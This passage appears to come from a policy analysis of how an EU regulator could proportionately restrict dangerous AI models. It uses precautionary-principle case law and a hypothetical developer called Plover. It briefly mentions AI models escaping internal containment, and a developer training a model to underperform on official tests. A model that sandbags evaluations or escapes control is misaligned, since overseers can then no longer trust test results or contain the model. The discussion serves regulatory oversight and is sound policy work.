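These figures describe one kind of ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The result does not show how long a model can work unsupervised. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and METR has found that models do worse on messier work.

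A hundredfold increase in task length does not make a model a hundred times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that getting from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Small errors in the doubling time also compound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But if a doubling time of 3.6 months were off by 10%, growth over two years could be anywhere from about 67-fold to 170-fold.

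Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks extrapolations from benchmark scores badly overstate what AI can do in practice. One implied that in September 2026 the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work inside the company, which would make that estimate about 12 minutes.

Even a perfect measure of the length of tasks a model can complete would not measure how dangerous it is. A model that can do a year's worth of programming may be harmless if its developer keeps it secure, while a poisoner could learn the one fact they were missing from a ten-minute conversation with a weaker model.

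The trend matters to a regulator mainly because evidence about a model goes out of date. After two years, the developer will probably have replaced the model that the Commission investigated. If the case was about what that model could do, the final decision may concern a product that few people still use. Evidence of careless testing stays relevant longer, because the developer may use the same procedures for the next model.

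### When a heavy first measure is proportionate

The necessity test lets a regulator begin with a heavy measure if milder ones would take effect too late. Suppose a chatbot run by Plover, the imaginary video platform, starts giving people usable instructions for making a nerve agent. An order to filter the answers would be enough if Plover could build a reliable filter within hours. If it could not, suspending the chatbot would be the mildest measure that would work.

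The suspension would still have to pass the balance part of the test. That would be easy for a chatbot people use for entertainment and harder if hospitals relied on the same model to read scans. The regulator might then suspend the public chatbot and leave the hospitals' version running under supervision.

This reasoning supports protective measures but not fines. The Commission can fine a model developer only for an intentional or negligent breach, however severe the risk. A regulator that fears a sudden disaster therefore needs the power to issue orders quickly, which a higher turnover-based cap on fines would not provide.

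### Antibiotics, pesticides and scientific uncertainty

The regulator will often be unsure how large the risk is. The precautionary principle in EU law lets authorities act against a potential risk to health, safety or the environment before scientists have established how serious it is.

The leading case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Bacteria in the animals might become resistant to it and pass that resistance to bacteria in humans, making related medicines less useful. The Council of the EU banned the additive in December 1998. Pfizer was the world's only producer, according to the case commentary *Precautionary principle*, and it asked the court to annul the ban. An EU scientific committee had advised that the additive posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it.

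In *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) ruled against Pfizer. It held that the EU institutions did not have to wait for the harm to occur or prove conclusively that the risk was real, but they needed a scientific assessment by experts and could not act on "mere conjecture". It was then up to the institutions to decide how much risk society should accept, although they could not insist on zero risk. They could also reject the experts' conclusion if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality.

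As in other technically complex cases, judges defer to the regulator but closely examine its reasons and evidence. A company that disputes a complex factual assessment has to show that the assessment is implausible.

A later case concerned how quickly a regulator may act. In March 2012 new studies suggested that neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides, were harming bees. The Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority to assess three of them by the end of the year, then restricted all three in May 2013. Bayer argued that the assessment was rushed and that the Commission should have waited for new guidance on testing.

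In May 2021 the Court of Justice rejected Bayer's final appeal. Everyone accepted that a later deadline would have allowed a better assessment, which might have ruled out some of the risks. But the Commission had to act promptly, so it could rely on the science available at the deadline instead of waiting for studies still under way. It had to produce "solid and convincing evidence" that raised reasonable doubt about whether the insecticides still met the conditions for approval. Bayer then had to show that they did.

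The Commission lost a similar case because it had not considered the consequences of acting. On the day the General Court upheld the limits on neonicotinoids, it also annulled limits on fipronil, an insecticide made by BASF (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions*, 2018). According to New Food's *Bayer assessing legal options after EU court upholds neonicotinoid restrictions*, the Commission had not compared the consequences of restricting fipronil with those of doing nothing. That omission was enough for the court to annul the limits, regardless of the danger to bees.

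A precautionary measure is also provisional, because research may resolve the uncertainty that justified it. The regulation that banned virginiamycin required the Commission to re-examine the ban by the end of 2000 in light of new studies. A regulator that suspended an AI model would likewise have to keep testing it, and lift or narrow the suspension if the results were reassuring.

No EU court seems to have applied the precautionary principle to an AI model. The principle covers public safety in general, so the Commission could invoke it to argue that a restriction under the AI Act is "necessary and appropriate". But feed additives and pesticides need approval before sale, and the law requires the producer to show that a pesticide is safe. A developer can release a model without approval, so the Commission would probably have to prove more of its case than it did against Bayer.

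The evidence would have to concern the particular model. Test results showing that the model gave working instructions for a weapon would probably count as solid evidence. METR's trend would not be enough on its own, because it gives no reason to think that one model is more dangerous than another.

### Objections to acting early

Estimates of the danger can differ enough to change the right decision. Suppose a regulator considers delaying Plover's next model for four weeks of tests, which would cost Plover and its customers €20 million. A dangerous release would cause €5 billion in damage, and the tests would prevent 60% of such releases. If there is a 1% chance that the model is dangerous, the delay avoids an expected loss of:

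0.01 × 0.6 × €5 billion = €30 million.

The delay is then worth its cost. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected saving is only €15 million, and the delay costs more than it saves. No one can measure such a probability precisely for a new model, so a judge who only asks whether the regulator's estimate is plausible could accept either figure.

Bayer made a similar complaint after losing its appeal. A spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2021) that the Commission now seemed to have "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence. This overstates the ruling, since the Commission can open a review easily but still needs solid evidence to restrict a product. But the worry is fair for AI. Developers cannot fully explain how their models work, so a determined official could find some reasonable doubt about almost any of them.

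Suspending a model can also harm people other than its developer. Suppose a small company sells software that turns doctors' dictation into patient records, and the software runs on Plover's model. If the regulator suspends the model, the company immediately has nothing to sell, although it has broken no rule and nobody asked for its views. Some users might switch to a less safe model. The fipronil ruling suggests that the Commission has to consider such effects before it acts, even in urgent cases.

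The developer also has less chance to defend itself. Bayer was able to comment several times, but the Court of Justice held that the right to be heard did not entitle it to time for new studies. Like OpenAI in Italy, an AI developer might have little chance to comment before an emergency order, even if it could have explained an alarming test result. A regulator could reduce the problem by giving the developer 48 hours to comment, unless the harm might occur sooner.

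Losing a court case over a ban would do a regulator more harm than losing one over a fine. The Commission can repay a fine with interest, but it cannot give a company back the sales it lost under a ban. Syngenta, which makes one of the restricted neonicotinoids, sued for €367.9 million in compensation plus continuing losses. It lost, but a regulator that wrongly banned a popular AI model might face a much larger claim. Developers might also take the next emergency order less seriously and keep a dangerous model running while they asked a court to suspend the order. These risks are a good reason to save emergency orders for cases with strong evidence, though they would not justify ignoring such evidence when it appears.

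### A model used only inside the company

Suppose a company called Plover trains a powerful model, decides it is too risky to sell, and instead uses it internally to write software and design later models. A recall would have no effect because no customer has the model, but the model could still escape or an employee could steal it.

The AI Act may not apply. According to its preamble, the duties of model developers should not cover a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that a model that writes the code for Plover's public chatbot is essential to that chatbot. The argument would be weaker if employees used the model only for research that had not yet led to a product.

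If the Act does apply, the middle steps of the ladder still work. The Commission could ask how Plover contains the model, send experts to test it on Plover's computers, and request safeguards such as cutting the model's internet access. A fine would also work, because Plover could pay it from its other sales. Cutting internet access would be easier to justify than making Plover stop using the model, since it deals with the risk of escape and lets most of the research continue.

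California's SB 53 covers internal models more clearly. Large developers must address catastrophic risks from internal use in their published frameworks and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks. But SB 53's maximum penalties are much lower than the AI Act's, and the state would have to rely on an older law, such as public nuisance law, to stop dangerous internal use.

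A regulator may also struggle to find out what is happening inside a company, even when the company cooperates. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

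*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main finding as AI capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR added that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The Commission could overcome the secrecy more easily than METR, because it can demand documents under threat of a fine and EU judges can examine confidential material. But these powers would not remove the uncertainty. If experts with extensive access cannot agree on what the evidence means, the Commission might struggle to show that the evidence is solid and convincing.

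### A model whose weights are already public

Some developers publish a model's weights, so that anyone can download the model and run it. Within hours there may be thousands of copies around the world. The developer cannot recall these copies, and users can remove the safeguards by training the model further. Periodic penalty payments would also be pointless, since the developer could not end the breach even if it tried to comply with the order.

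The Commission could still ask Plover to take down the official copy and ask websites to stop hosting others. That would inconvenience casual users but hardly slow a criminal group that already has the file. As more copies spread, the order would protect fewer people and mostly burden researchers and small companies, making it harder to defend on both suitability and balance.

Other steps would do more. Anyone can test a public model, so the Commission would not need Plover's permission to evaluate it. The Commission could warn the people most at risk, such as software companies whose products the model can be used to attack, and require safeguards from companies that offer the model as an online service in the EU. It could also fine Plover for releasing the model without a proper risk assessment, which might make other developers more careful, though it would not undo the release.

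The best time for a heavy measure is therefore before the release. If early tests gave solid evidence of a grave danger, an order to hold back the weights for a few weeks could pass the necessity test, because nothing the Commission did later would work as well. If the order proved mistaken, Plover would lose those weeks, but a mistaken release could not be undone. The delay would prevent little harm, however, if similar models were already public, so the Commission would have to show what this one added to the danger.

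The AI Act may be weakest before a model is released, when an order would do the most good. A developer could argue that an unreleased model is still in testing, which the Act excludes, and the Commission's power to order interim measures has a doubtful legal basis.

### Proposals for a better ladder

A regulator could save time by announcing in advance which test results call for which safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish risk thresholds, which are limits on how likely a given level of harm may be, from capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model may be able to do without safeguards. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to measure against, and recommend using them to set capability thresholds, which would then guide most decisions.

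Such thresholds are suitable only if the tests keep up with the models. METR warns that its earlier set of tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and the best models have since passed that level. A developer might also train a model to do badly on the official test. On necessity, an automatic ban would be risky, since Luxembourg's judges annulled Amazon's fine partly because the regulator had imposed it almost automatically. It would be safer to give a developer whose model crosses a threshold a week to show that its safeguards are adequate. That would also help with balance, because the developer of a harmless model would lose only a few days.

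**Interim orders that expire.** The Digital Services Act already requires interim measures to run for a specified period, and in a 2000 policy paper on the precautionary principle the Commission accepted that precautionary measures should be open to review. A law on AI models could let an order lapse after 28 days unless the regulator produced new evidence. If the suspended model brought in 5% of Plover's sales, the order would cost it about:

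0.05 × €27.4 million × 28 = €38.4 million.

This is a lot to lose before anyone has proved a breach, but a developer would lose far more under an open-ended ban. The time limit makes the order easier to justify on necessity and balance. The order's suitability depends on whether 28 days is long enough to test the model or fix the fault. If the order lapsed before tests on an open-weight model were finished, the developer could publish the weights and no later order would help. The regulator might also renew orders out of habit, so a judge should approve each renewal.

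**Binding commitments with set penalties.** Ayres and Braithwaite, who proposed the enforcement pyramid, also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules and the regulator approves and enforces them. Plover could promise to report any model that escapes from a test within 24 hours, and agree in advance to pay €5 million each time it failed to. The penalty should be for failing to report an escape, not for the escape itself, because a penalty for escapes would give Plover a reason to hide them.

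This is the easiest proposal to defend on necessity and balance, because the company has agreed to the terms. It could also cover internal models and testing without a dispute over whether the AI Act applies. Its suitability is less certain, because a company will tend to offer promises it can easily keep, and a rich one may decide that breaking them is worth €5 million. The legislature would also have to amend the AI Act, which does not clearly allow fines on model developers for broken commitments, let alone fines of a fixed amount.

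*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) discusses requiring a licence to release the most capable models, and possibly to develop them. A licence reverses the usual order of enforcement because the developer, like a pesticide maker, has to show that its product is safe enough before going ahead. The regulator then does not have to justify intervening during an emergency.

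Licensing is the most suitable of these proposals for open-weight models, and the only one that would let a regulator stop a dangerous internal model before the developer built it. It is also the hardest to justify as necessary, because most models are harmless and a less restrictive duty to notify the regulator and wait 30 days might catch nearly all the dangerous ones. A legislature could address this by requiring licenses only for models above a very high threshold. In balancing the benefits against the burdens, it would have to consider that large developers can afford the paperwork more easily than their smaller competitors, and that a slow licensing office would delay useful models too. Judges would probably defer to the legislature on these choices if it had seriously considered them.

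A licence would not remove the need for quick orders later. The EU had approved all three neonicotinoids before the new studies on bees appeared, and the Commission then took about 14 months to restrict the pesticides.
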